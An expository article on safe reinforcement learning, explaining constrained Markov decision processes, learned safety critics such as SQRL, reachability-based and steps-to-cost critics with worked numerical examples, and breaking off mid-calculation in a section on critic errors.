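# Learned safety critics and constraint models in reinforcement learning

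## Reward, cost and the limits a designer sets

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, usually with the goal of collecting as much numerical reward as possible. Many applications also need limits. A warehouse robot should not hit people on its way to a shelf, and a chatbot should not give dangerous instructions just to be helpful. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to train agents that respect such limits. Engineers can specify some limits by hand, but the system has to learn others. A safety critic is a network that learns to predict future harm from the agent's situation and intended action. A constraint model learns what counts as a violation. The standard framework for both is the constrained Markov decision process, in which a designer chooses one quantity to maximise and another to keep below a set limit.

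### Agents, rewards and values

In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto call the learner and decision maker the agent, and everything outside it the environment. At each time step, the agent observes a state $s$ (for example, a robot's position and battery level) and takes an action $a$. The environment responds with a new state and a reward $r$. The policy $\pi$ is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. It is usually a neural network, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it picks action $a$ in state $s$. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish.

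Actions have delayed consequences, so the agent has to weigh later rewards against immediate ones. A discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward by how far off it is: with $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 three steps ahead counts as 7.29 now. The value function is the discounted total that a policy can expect from a given state onwards:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big]$$

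The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ means an average over all randomness in the environment and in the policy's choices. A related quantity, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, also fixes the first action, so it can be used to evaluate a single choice.

The agent has to estimate these values from experience. In actor-critic methods, one network (the actor) is the policy and another (the critic) estimates value. Training makes an action more likely when it turns out better than the critic estimated, and less likely when it turns out worse. Using a critic makes learning steadier. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that learned value functions reduce the noise in each policy update but generally introduce some bias.

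### Adding a cost and a limit

The constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, keeps a second running total beside the reward. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, gave the subject a unified treatment. The problems there came from engineering: a single controller has to handle delays, losses and throughput, and it minimises one cost while inequality constraints hold the others in check. Reinforcement learning took over the form. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a CMDP as an ordinary decision process (states, actions, transition probabilities, reward, discount factor, starting distribution) with a constraint attached. In the most popular version the constraint consists of a cost function $c(s,a)$, which marks harm or rule-breaking at a time step, a discount factor $\gamma_c$ for that cost,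 and a cost limit $d$. The problem is then

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma_c^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

Suppose a delivery robot can take two routes to its customer. The bridge has an expected reward of 10, but the robot fails on 20% of crossings. The detour has an expected reward of 6, and the robot fails on 1% of trips. Both reward figures are averages that include the failed trips. The cost is 1 if a trip ends in failure and 0 otherwise, so the expected cost per trip is the probability of failure. Each trip involves only one choice, so discounting has no effect.

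Suppose the designer limits the failure probability to 0.05, and let $p$ be the share of trips on which the robot takes the bridge. Its failure probability is $0.2p + 0.01(1-p)$, or $0.01 + 0.19p$. Its expected reward is $10p + 6(1-p)$, or $6 + 4p$. Reward rises with $p$, so the best policy takes the bridge as often as the limit allows. This gives $p = 0.04/0.19 \approx 0.21$ and an expected reward of about 6.84 per trip.

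| Limit on failure probability | Share of trips over the bridge | Expected reward per trip |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.01 | no policy qualifies | – |
| 0.01 | 0% | 6.00 |
| 0.05 | 21% | 6.84 |
| 0.10 | 47% | 7.89 |
| 0.20 or more | 100% | 10.00 |

With a failure limit of 0.2, the robot behaves exactly as it would with no safety requirement. At 0.01, it can only take the detour. Between these limits, each extra percentage point of permitted failure raises the reward by about 0.21.

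The solution is unusual because it randomises. A robot that had to choose the same route every time would have to take the detour, earning 6 and leaving most of its allowance unused. In CMDPs generally, the best policy may need to randomise and may depend on where the agent starts, whereas an ordinary decision process always has a deterministic policy that is best from every starting point. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), drawing on Altman's book, shows this with a two-state example. One way to randomise is the mixed policy described in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019), in which the system picks one policy at random at the start of an episode and follows it to the end. The robot would pick the bridge on about 21 trips in 100.

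A designer might not accept this. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* points out that random decisions are hard to defend where someone must answer for them, as in autonomous driving. The limit of 0.05 also holds only on average over trips, so a customer whose parcel goes over the bridge still faces a 20% chance of losing it. If the designer meant that no trip should carry a risk above 0.05, that is a different constraint, and only the detour satisfies it.

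### Why a limit is not a fixed penalty

A simpler scheme would drop the limit and subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward for each failure. The bridge would then have an expected value of $10 - 0.2\lambda$ and the detour $6 - 0.01\lambda$, which are equal when $\lambda = 4/0.19$, about 21.05. The best policy always takes the detour if the penalty is larger than this, and always takes the bridge if it is smaller, failing four times as often as the designer allows. When the two values are equal, every mixture of the routes scores about 5.79, including always taking the bridge, so no fixed penalty makes the 21% mix the only best policy.

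The designer also has to know a lot before choosing a fine. OpenAI introduced *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of test environments for constrained agents, with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and is fined for each collision. If the fine is fixed at the start, high enough pay makes reckless driving profitable. In the constrained version, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises or lowers the fine until the car meets that rate.

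The robot's choice is one example of a wider problem. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. The paper shows that no fixed weighting of the rewards for being in each place can ensure that the agent learns to do this. If the two regions are weighted heavily, the best plan is to stay in one of them for ever. With light weights, the agent spends half its time at the base, which leaves less than a third for each region. At the weighting between these two cases, every policy scores the same, so the reward can't guide learning towards the right one. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) states the general result that there is a class of goals, including constrained problems, that no stationary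 reward function can express. A stationary reward depends only on state and action and does not change with time.

In the robot's problem, the right mixture ties for best at one level of the fine, but in some other problems no penalty makes the right answer optimal. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives the example of minimising $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below some level $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The answer is $x = \arcsin \epsilon$. If a penalty $k \sin x$ replaces the limit, every coefficient $k$ below 1 gives $x = \pi/2$, which breaks the limit, and every coefficient above 1 gives $x = 0$, which is needlessly strict. Even when a suitable coefficient exists, finding it can take many training runs. In an experiment that required a neural network to do without half of its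 parameters, a search over penalties took seven full training runs to reach a satisfactory result.

Ramirez and colleagues also object that penalties weaken accountability, which may be the more important objection here. A stated limit is a claim about the trained system that anyone can check. If a company relaxes the limit from 0.05 to 0.1, the change is visible, whereas the same relaxation made by lowering a penalty coefficient can pass for routine tuning. They accept penalties for soft preferences, and they concede that a system may meet a limit on its training data and break it on new data.

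### Limits on the average, on the chance of failure and on every step

So far, expected cost and probability of failure have been equal because the robot can fail only once per trip, but they can differ when harm can recur. A robot that bumps into ten things on one trip in a hundred, and nothing on the others, has an expected 0.1 bumps per trip but only a 0.01 probability of bumping into anything. It therefore exceeds a limit of 0.05 on expected bumps per trip but meets a limit of 0.05 on the probability of a bump.

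A probability limit requires the agent to stay out of a set of unsafe states for the whole episode with at least a given probability, such as 95%. Mestres and colleagues argue that many requirements in robotics, such as avoiding collisions, naturally take this form, and stress that it is not equivalent to a limit on expected cumulative cost. The probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so capping the expected number, without discounting, also caps the probability. Wachi and colleagues call this a conservative approximation. It is safe to use, but it rules out some acceptable policies, such as one that rarely enters an unsafe state but stays there for many steps when it does.

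The strictest kind of limit must hold at every step, often with certainty. A speed limit is one example, and it may change from one stretch of road to the next. Some caps on a total can be rewritten in this form. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose energy use must stay below its battery charge until it reaches a charging station. If the car tracks its remaining charge, the cap on the whole journey becomes a rule that no step may use more charge than remains. Wachi and colleagues prove that this conversion works in general for caps on a total that must hold with certainty. They also note that stricter constraints usually mean lower reward. For the delivery robot, requiring that it never fail rules out both routes.

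Many methods aim to satisfy the limit only once training has finished. Mestres and colleagues observe that the common algorithms for CMDPs generally do not guarantee that the agent stays within the limit while it is still learning. A robot that starts without knowing the bridge's failure rate of 0.2 will probably learn it by failing there several times, which does no harm in a simulator but might be unacceptable on a real bridge.

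### What people supply and what the agent learns

People supply four things in the robot's case:

- the reward for a delivery
- the indicator that marks a trip as a failure
- the limit of 0.05
- the training environment, which fixes how treacherous the bridge is

During training, the agent learns what each route tends to yield and how often each one fails, and it ends up with a policy that crosses the bridge on about 21% of trips. That figure follows from the four items on the list, although nobody set it directly. Someone who saw only the robot's behaviour could easily take it for the robot's own prudence.

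The external criterion is the standard, set outside the agent, for judging whether the agent's behaviour succeeds or fails. For the robot, it consists of the reward, the failure indicator and the limit. The environment is separate from the criterion but determines which behaviour meets it. If the bridge failed only 4% of the time, the robot could cross on every trip and still meet the same criterion.

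An agent may know its reward function in detail and even compute it. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto still place the computation of reward outside the agent, because it defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) separates two questions about any artificial system: whether it evaluates its own behaviour, and whether the criteria for that evaluation arise from the system itself. Reinforcement learning agents evaluate their own behaviour as part of learning, but the reward function that supplies their criteria comes from outside. A cost function and a limit that a designer writes are external in the same way. The agent can direct itself in the narrow sense that it can keep a running estimate of how well it is doing by a standard it had no part in setting.

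A constraint can enter this arrangement at three places. The first is a safety critic, a network that learns from recorded failures much as an ordinary critic learns from rewards. For the robot, it would return roughly 0.2 for the bridge and 0.01 for the detour. The second is a constraint model, which replaces the failure indicator when nobody can write one. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes explicit constraints, which have a formula that a computer can check, from implicit ones, which have no accurate formula, so the system must learn to test whether an action is acceptable. For example, a robot's owners may not want it to frighten pedestrians, but it has no sensor for fright. The third is an outer loop around the training. The inner loop trains the policy under a given fine, and the outer loop raises the fine (the Lagrange multiplier) when failures exceed the limit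 and lowers it when they fall below. For the delivery robot, it would push the fine towards 21.05. Designers can combine these parts, because an outer loop needs some estimate of how often the current policy fails, and a safety critic can provide it.

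## Safety critics: learning to predict failure

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) gave the safety critic its current form, an estimate of how likely an action is to end in failure. Other critics predict the total future harm, the worst future moment or the number of steps before something goes wrong, and the different kinds are easy to confuse.

### From a failure label to a prediction

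A safety critic learns from a failure indicator $I(s)$, which is 1 if state $s$ is a failure and 0 otherwise. As Srinivasan and colleagues point out, this indicator is often easy to write. For example, a program can check whether a robot has fallen over or dropped an object. Listing all the earlier states and actions that lead to a fall is much harder, so the critic has to learn them.

Suppose that the episode ends at the first failure. As on the delivery robot's trips, expected cost then equals the probability of failure. If the current state is a failure, that probability is 1. Otherwise it is the average of the probabilities at the states that could come next:

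$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\; \mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the policy takes there. This is a Bellman equation, which defines the value at one step in terms of the value at the next. To train the critic, the system takes a recorded step, computes the right-hand side with a slightly older copy of the network, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the two sides. Training spreads information about a fall backwards, first to the action just before it and then to earlier ones.

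The equation has a flaw, which shows up when the agent can go round in circles. Suppose two safe states lead only to each other. The equation requires their failure probabilities to be equal, so the correct answer of 0 satisfies it, but so does 0.5. The usual remedy is a safety discount $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$, a number below 1:

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\; \gamma_{\text{safe}}\, \mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big]$$

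With the discount, going once round the loop gives $Q = \gamma_{\text{safe}}^2 Q$, so $Q$ must be 0. More generally, the discount makes the update a contraction, meaning that each update shrinks the gap between any two candidate critics by at least a fixed factor. Repeated updates therefore converge to a single critic.

### How a discount understates risk

The delivery robot's bridge had a failure probability of 0.20. Suppose that crossing it takes two steps, each with a 10.56% chance of a fall. The robot gets across with probability $0.8944^2$, or 0.80, which leaves the risk at 0.20 as before. With a safety discount of 0.9, a perfectly trained critic would give these values for the second step and then the first:

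$$Q_2 = 0.9 \times 0.1056 \approx 0.095$$

$$Q_1 = 0.9 \times (0.1056 \times 1 + 0.8944 \times 0.095) \approx 0.17$$

The critic gives the bridge a score of 0.17, so a designer who blocks every action that scores above 0.18 would let the robot onto it, although the true risk is above 0.18. This score is the exact solution of the discounted equation, so the critic has made no error. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo et al., 2021) interprets a discount as the probability that the episode continues. Under this interpretation, 0.17 is the probability of a fall if the trip had a 10% chance of being called off before each step.

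A stricter threshold does not fully solve the problem, because discounting reduces the weight of distant dangers more than that of near ones. The table compares the bridge with a fall that is certain to happen in seven steps' time.

| Safety discount | Score for the bridge (true risk 0.20) | Score for a certain fall seven steps ahead (true risk 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
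| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

The last two rows are realistic, since Srinivasan and colleagues used a discount of 0.7 by default and 0.65 in one environment, with a default threshold of 0.1. With the defaults, an action that leads to a certain fall in seven steps passes the check. But the system checks again at every step, and the score rises above 0.1 when the fall is six steps away. This is good enough only if the robot can still recover in six steps. A walking robot that has begun to stumble might, but a heavy vehicle with a long braking distance might not.

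### SQRL: practising where failure is cheap

Safety critics need examples of failure to learn from. Safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning (SQRL), a method by Srinivasan and colleagues, therefore splits training into two phases. In pre-training, the agent practises a task in which failure does little harm, perhaps because it runs in simulation or because the robot moves slowly. In fine-tuning, the agent learns a new and riskier task with the critic already in place. The reward and the physics may change between the phases, but the definition of failure stays the same.

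The critic is useful only if it has seen a wide range of situations, including bad ones. SQRL trains its policy with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that rewards the policy for varied behaviour as well as for success at the task. A mask then removes the actions that the critic scores as too dangerous. If $\pi$ is the raw policy and $\epsilon$ is the threshold, the masked policy $\bar\pi$ is

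$$\bar{\pi}(a \mid s) \propto \begin{cases} \pi(a \mid s) & \text{if } Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) \le \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

During fine-tuning, the system draws a batch of candidate actions from the raw policy, discards those that score above the threshold, and samples from the rest in proportion to the raw policy's probabilities. If no candidate passes, it takes the one with the lowest score. In the experiments, these fallback actions typically steadied the robot but reduced reward for the rest of the episode. During pre-training, the system favors candidates just below the threshold, because they give the critic the most information about where the boundary lies.

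In addition to the mask, fine-tuning adds a term $\nu(\epsilon - Q_{\text{safe}})$ to the policy's objective, where $\nu$ is a Lagrange multiplier. This term encourages the policy to propose actions that will pass the mask. The policy itself may therefore become safer, but the improvement can't be determined from a low failure rate measured with the mask in place.

#### Whose failures should the critic predict?

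The probability of failure depends on the policy, because the policy determines what the agent does next. Suppose a path leads to a junction where one branch is safe and the other goes over a ledge. A half-trained policy picks the ledge half the time. A critic that evaluates this policy without the mask will rate the risk of the path at about 0.5, and the mask will then block the path. But a masked agent would never take the ledge, so the path is safe for that agent. Srinivasan and colleagues make this argument about training data in general. If the data includes reckless behaviour from early in training, a cautious action can look dangerous because of what the agent did afterwards. They therefore define the critic's target as the failure probability of the masked policy.

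That makes the definition circular, since the critic determines the mask and the mask determines which policy the critic evaluates. SQRL trains the critic and the policy together. After each stretch of policy training, it runs the masked policy for a few episodes and updates the critic on them.

The implementation departs from the theory by drawing the next action $a'$ on the right-hand side of the Bellman equation from the unmasked policy. It does so because, early in training, the critic predicted that most actions would fail, and the mask therefore rejected many safe ones. The experiments thus tested a compromise between the two kinds of critic, with states from masked runs and next actions from the unmasked policy.

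#### What the guarantee assumes

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy the agent goes through during fine-tuning keeps its discounted probability of failure below $\epsilon$. The proof rests on four assumptions:

1. The critic is exact for every state and action that the agent has experienced.
2. Any action that can lead directly to a failure state does so with probability greater than $\epsilon$.
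3. The pre-training data cover the states and actions that come up in fine-tuning.
4. Every safe state offers at least one action that can lead to another safe state.

The second assumption is needed because the critic learned its scores from the pre-trained policy, while fine-tuning produces new policies that may choose differently among the permitted actions. Suppose a shortcut carries a 4% chance of a fall, and the old policy took it once and then behaved safely. With a threshold of 0.05, the mask allows it. A new policy that takes a similar shortcut on 20 steps in a row will fall with probability $1 - 0.96^{20}$, which is about 0.56. The second assumption rules this out by requiring every dangerous step to be risky enough for the mask to block it on its own. Many real hazards violate this assumption, as does the two-step bridge with a threshold of 0.18, since each step has a risk of only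 0.1056.

Srinivasan and colleagues say they make these assumptions for the analysis, not in the experiments. A neural network will not be exact, and a new task is quite likely to lead the agent into unfamiliar states. They list unfamiliar inputs as a problem for future work. Conservative critics, which deliberately overestimate risk, are one response to the first assumption. The guarantee also applies to the discounted probability, so it would hold for the bridge at a score of 0.17 even if the robot fell on a fifth of its crossings.

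#### Results in three simulated environments

The first environment was a flat world with a narrow bridge between two pits of lava. Random noise disturbed the agent's movements, and a longer route avoided the pits. In the second, a four-legged robot called Minitaur learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second in pre-training and had to reach 0.4 in fine-tuning. In the third, a robot hand with 24 joints rotated a cube, first by a quarter turn and then by a larger angle, and dropping the cube counted as failure. The study mainly compared SQRL with soft actor-critic that had the same pre-training but no safety critic, and also with four earlier methods for limiting risk.

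| Environment | With the safety critic | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation between lava pits | falls in about 1% of episodes while learning | other methods also learned the task well, but not safely |
| Faster walking | falls about 5% of the time while learning | about three times as many falls without the critic |
| Cube turning | fewest drops of any method | better task performance without the critic, but more drops |

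In the walking task, the critic also made learning faster and steadier. A fall ends the episode and its reward, so an agent that falls less often gets more useful practice. In the cube task, the critic was too cautious, and the hand turned the cube less well. The same mask can therefore help or hinder the task, depending on whether the actions it blocks were worth trying. All these results come from simulation, where the agent could fail as often as needed during pre-training.

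Srinivasan and colleagues tested the effect of the threshold in the lava environment, which closely resembles the delivery robot's choice of routes. With a threshold of 0.05, the agent took the long way round the pits, and with 0.2 it went straight between them. The pattern held over repeated trials. As with the delivery robot, the designer's choice of threshold determined how cautious the agent was. The test covered only two settings, and with a discount of 0.65, neither threshold was a true probability of failure.

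The mask also applies a stricter kind of limit than the standard CMDP, because it caps the risk of each decision rather than the average risk over trips. With a threshold of 0.05 and an accurate, undiscounted critic, the mask would never let the delivery robot cross the bridge, whereas the CMDP with the same limit allowed some crossings.

### Total harm, the worst moment and the chance of failure

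Suppose a robot can take two trips through a crowded room. On the first, it scrapes furniture ten times, starting at step 2, and presses in 1 cm each time. On the second, it hits a table once, at step 8, and pushes 5 cm into it. Four kinds of critic would measure these trips differently. The figures in the table leave out discounting.

| Critic | Question it answers | Ten scrapes of 1 cm | One collision of 5 cm |
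|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative cost | How much harm will there be in total? | 10 | 5 |
| Worst case | How bad will the worst moment be? | 1 | 5 |
| Failure probability | Will there be any failure at all? | 1 | 1 |
| Steps to violation | How soon will the first failure come? | 2 | 8 |

The cumulative-cost critic scores the second trip as safer, the worst-case critic scores the first as safer, and the failure critic scores them equally. The standard CMDP uses the cumulative critic. It has the same form as an ordinary value function, with cost in place of reward, and it does not treat failure as the end of the episode. It suits harms that add up, such as wear on a machine, but it can mislead when a collision must not happen, because a low total may still include a serious accident.

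#### The worst-case critic

The worst-case critic comes from control theory, where engineers use a technique called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to find the states from which a system can stay safe. The method starts with a graded safety signal $\ell(s)$, which is positive when the system breaks a constraint and negative when it has room to spare. The value of a state is the largest value of $\ell$ that the system will reach from there, assuming it acts as safely as possible:

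$$V(s) = \max\big\{\ell(s),\; \min_a V(s')\big\}$$

The sign of $V$ shows whether the system can avoid a violation forever, and its magnitude shows the margin. Engineers traditionally solved such equations on a grid of states. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) puts the practical limit at six variables.

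Reinforcement learning could help with larger systems, but its algorithms expected rewards that add up over time, and this equation takes a maximum. It also lacks the contraction property, for the same reason as the undiscounted failure equation. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, solved both problems with a discounted version:

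$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \max\big\{\ell(s),\; \min_a V(s')\big\}$$

The formula can be understood by treating $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability $1-\gamma$ the episode ends now, so the worst moment is the present one; otherwise it continues, and the worst moment may lie ahead. Some papers reverse the sign of $\ell$ and use a minimum instead of a maximum. Fisac and colleagues checked values learned this way against exact and numerical solutions, then learned safe sets and control policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables.

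A discount can hide danger here too. For example, suppose a robot's brakes have failed four steps from a wall. Its safety signal runs $-4, -3, -2, -1$ and then $+1$ at the crash, where it stays. The undiscounted value is $+1$ at every step because the crash is certain. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the values from the crash backwards are 1, 0.8, 0.52, 0.17 and $-0.25$, so the critic classes the robot as safe four steps from the wall. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value at the same point is 0.86, which signals danger. Designers therefore usually raise the discount towards 1 during training. Hsu and colleagues note that the discounted safety value is not guaranteed to err on the cautious side. Their own version, for tasks where a system must reach a target as well as avoid failure, has that guarantee.

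In practice, slow learning may be a bigger problem than the discount. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained worst-case critics for the Unitree G1 humanoid robot and measured how early each one warned of a fall or collision. A critic trained with the discounted one-step equation gave about 22% of the possible warning time in simulation and classed 49% to 60% of doomed states as safe. The paper's method trains the critic on longer stretches of experience. For each state, it picks a random number of steps $n$ and takes the worst safety signal over those steps. With probability $\delta^n$, it also includes the critic's own estimate of what follows. Using the estimate with this probability, where $\delta$ is below 1, keeps the update a contraction. With an average stretch of about 100 steps, the critic gave 98% to 100% of the possible warning time and classed 0.2% to 6.5% of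 doomed states as safe.

When Chen and colleagues cut the stretch to a single step, in effect using the old method without its discount, the warning time was still only 22% to 26%, so the discount was not the main cause of the gap. Each update moved information about a fall back by only one step, and 2,000 updates were too few. On the physical robot, the new critic gave 74% of the possible warning before a thrown ball hit, against 14% for the old one. When people pushed the robot, the advantage was smaller, 81% against 62%, and a version that predicted only about two steps ahead did slightly better than both. The researchers suggest that noisy sensors make distant predictions less reliable. These critics only gave warnings and did not control the robot.

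#### When the outcome is uncertain

The worst-case value fits a deterministic world, where each state and policy lead to one future. In a random world it becomes hard to use. Almost any state carries some chance of an accident, so a critic that reported the worst possible outcome would condemn nearly everything, while an average of the worst outcomes would mix likelihood with severity. In 2023, Ganai, Gong and colleagues, in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the graded signal with the yes-or-no indicator. The worst moment of an episode is then 1 if there is any violation and 0 otherwise, and its average is the probability of a violation:

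$$\phi(s) = \max\big\{I(s),\; \mathbb{E}[\phi(s')]\big\}$$

This is the undiscounted failure equation in a different notation. If $I(s)$ is 1, both give 1, and if it is 0, both give the average over next states. If both critics evaluate the same policy, putting the indicator into the discounted equation of Fisac and colleagues likewise gives SQRL's discounted equation, so the two separate lines of work arrive at the same critic when failure is binary.

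Safety critics often differ in which policy they evaluate. With $\min_a$ in the equation, the critic assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible from now on, so a high value means that failure is unavoidable. Without it, a high value may only mean that the current policy takes avoidable risks. At the junction with the ledge, the first critic would predict no danger and the second might predict a great deal.

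Ganai and colleagues observe that a worst-case critic gives a weak training signal, because its value does not change when a policy eliminates nine small violations but keeps the largest. Their method therefore uses two critics. One estimates the probability of failure under the safest policy available, which determines how much weight to put on reward and how much on safety. The other estimates the cumulative cost of violations, so an agent that can no longer avoid every violation is still trained to limit the harm.

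### Putting reward and safety in one value

Most safe learning systems keep separate critics for reward and safety and combine them when choosing or training actions. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, combine them inside the value function. Their safety margin $g(s)$ has the opposite sign from $\ell$, so positive now means safe, and their safety critic $Q^{\text{safe}}_\pi$ estimates the smallest margin that the current policy will meet. Leaving out the adversarial disturbances that the full version also handles, the joint value is

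$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\min\{r, g(s)\} + \gamma \min\Big\{r + \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big],\; Q^{\text{safe}}_\pi(s,a)\Big\}$$

The second minimum caps the expected reward from an action at the action's safety value. An action that leads to a crash has a negative safety value, so no amount of expected reward can make it attractive.

The cap can also interfere with choices between safe actions. Suppose action A has an expected reward of 25 and a safety value of 2, while action B has 20 and 3. Both are safe and A is better. Ignoring the small first term, the caps reduce them to 2 and 3, so the agent picks B. If the designer multiplies the safety margin by 20, the safety values become 40 and 60, the caps no longer bind, and the agent picks A. A crash would still have a negative value. Rao and colleagues give a sufficient size for this multiplier:

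$$K^* = \frac{(2-\gamma)\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\delta}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in one step and $\delta$ is the smallest margin of any safe policy. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the multiplier is 1,010. If some safe policy has no margin, $\delta$ is 0 and no finite multiplier is guaranteed to be enough.

The joint value determines the policy, the safety critic evaluates that policy, and the resulting safety value caps the joint value. This makes the two values hard to train together, because a tiny change in the joint value can switch the preferred action and make the safety value jump. Rao and colleagues therefore update the safety critic faster than the joint value, so that its estimates reflect the current policy. For problems small enough that the values can be stored in a table, they prove under further assumptions that the method converges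 to the best policy that always stays safe.

In tests with neural networks on 11 simulated movement tasks, under disturbances designed to cause failure, the joint method's highest average cost on any task was 0.03 per episode. Methods that adjust a Lagrange multiplier were much less consistent, and one averaged a cost of about 153 on a running task because its training runs varied so widely. A safety filter, which steps in only when the task policy is about to leave the safe region, also kept costs low but often earned much less reward. On the hopping task, the filter had no failures but averaged a reward of 1,170, compared with 3,267 for the joint method. On one walking task, a Lagrangian method earned more than the joint method but failed in about a quarter of episodes.

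The approach needs a continuous safety margin and full knowledge of the state, whereas SQRL needs only a label that marks failure. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that such margins are often hard to specify in messy environments, that very large multipliers can make training unstable, and that the strict guarantee no longer holds once neural networks replace the table.

### Predicting how soon a violation will come

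A single failure probability doesn't show when failure is likely to happen. On the two-step bridge, the robot has a 10.56% chance of falling on the first step, a 9.44% chance of falling on the second and an 80% chance of crossing safely. The critic's 0.20 is the sum of the first two figures, and its discounted 0.17 is a weighted sum, $0.9 \times 0.1056 + 0.81 \times 0.0944$. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) trains a model, called a steps-to-cost model, to predict the whole distribution.

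The training labels come from counting. At the end of each episode, the system goes back through the states and records how many actions separated each one from the first unsafe state after it. If the episode contained no violation, every state gets the maximum count, the safety horizon. The network learns to assign high probability to the recorded count, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{H_s} \mathbb{1}[\delta(s) = t]\,\log p_t(s)$$

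where $\delta(s)$ is the recorded count, $p_t(s)$ is the predicted probability of a violation in exactly $t$ steps and $H_s$ is the horizon. The last slot stands for staying safe throughout. This is ordinary supervised learning, with no Bellman equation and no discount. To keep the output small, the system groups the steps into bins.

The system adds the model's prediction to the policy's input rather than using it to block actions, as SQRL does with its critic. The policy therefore sees its surroundings together with an estimate of how close it is to failure. Mani and colleagues use an experiment on a small grid island surrounded by water to explain why this might help. An agent without safety information fell in several times early on and came to treat every square as dangerous, so it stepped back and forth near the start until time ran out. A second agent, which received its distance from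 the water, learned which squares were risky and reached the goal.

In the main experiments, the agents had to learn the distances. The researchers added the model to constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a standard algorithm for CMDPs. In a task where a robot hand turns a pen, the number of drops during training fell from 6,667 to 4,797, and the average return rose from 4,154 to 7,176. In a driving task, the success rate rose from 9% to 47% and total collision costs fell by about a quarter. In one navigation task, the return nearly doubled, but the rate of violations fell by only about 7%. Thousands of failures remained in the pen task because the model started untrained and had to learn from the agent's own accidents. In SQRL, this learning happens in pre-training, before the agent starts the new task.

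Mani and colleagues also tried giving the policy a single failure probability for its current behaviour. That did not help CPO, which already had a cost critic with much the same information. A distribution over steps helped when it was trained only on the current policy's runs, and it helped more when the data included runs from earlier policies. The wider data cover more situations, and the predictions change less each time the policy changes. SQRL instead trains on recent, masked behaviour. An overestimate in SQRL rules out an action, whereas a policy that receives the prediction as an input can learn to discount it.

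The model also transferred between tasks. After training on a button-pressing task, it helped a new agent learn a navigation task faster, even with its weights frozen. A model trained from scratch on the navigation task eventually did better than the frozen one because the hazards were laid out differently. Training the transferred model further on the new task eliminated this difference.

The steps-to-cost model fails in a long one-way corridor that ends in a hazard, as Mani and colleagues acknowledge. An agent at the entrance can no longer avoid the hazard, but the model classes the entrance as safe because the hazard lies beyond its horizon. A heavily discounted failure critic makes nearly the same mistake, since it gave the certain fall seven steps ahead a score of only 0.08. The researchers consider such corridors untypical of most robots and other high-risk agents. Where they do occur,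 the designer needs a longer horizon or a discount factor closer to 1, and enough training for the predicted risk to propagate back to the entrance.

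## Errors in safety critics and the methods that allow for them

Even with a long horizon, a safety critic makes errors because it learns from a limited number of failures. When the critic overestimates an action's risk, the filter blocks the action and the agent may lose some reward, whereas an underestimate allows a dangerous action. These errors do not cancel out, because a filter that searches for a permitted action tends to find one whose risk the critic has underestimated.

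### How a search finds underestimated risks

Suppose a robot has 20 possible actions, each with a true risk of 0.10, and the filter permits only scores of 0.05 or less. A perfect critic would block all of them. Now suppose the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.04. An action passes if its error is −0.05 or lower, which happens about 10.6% of the time. The probability that at least one action passes is

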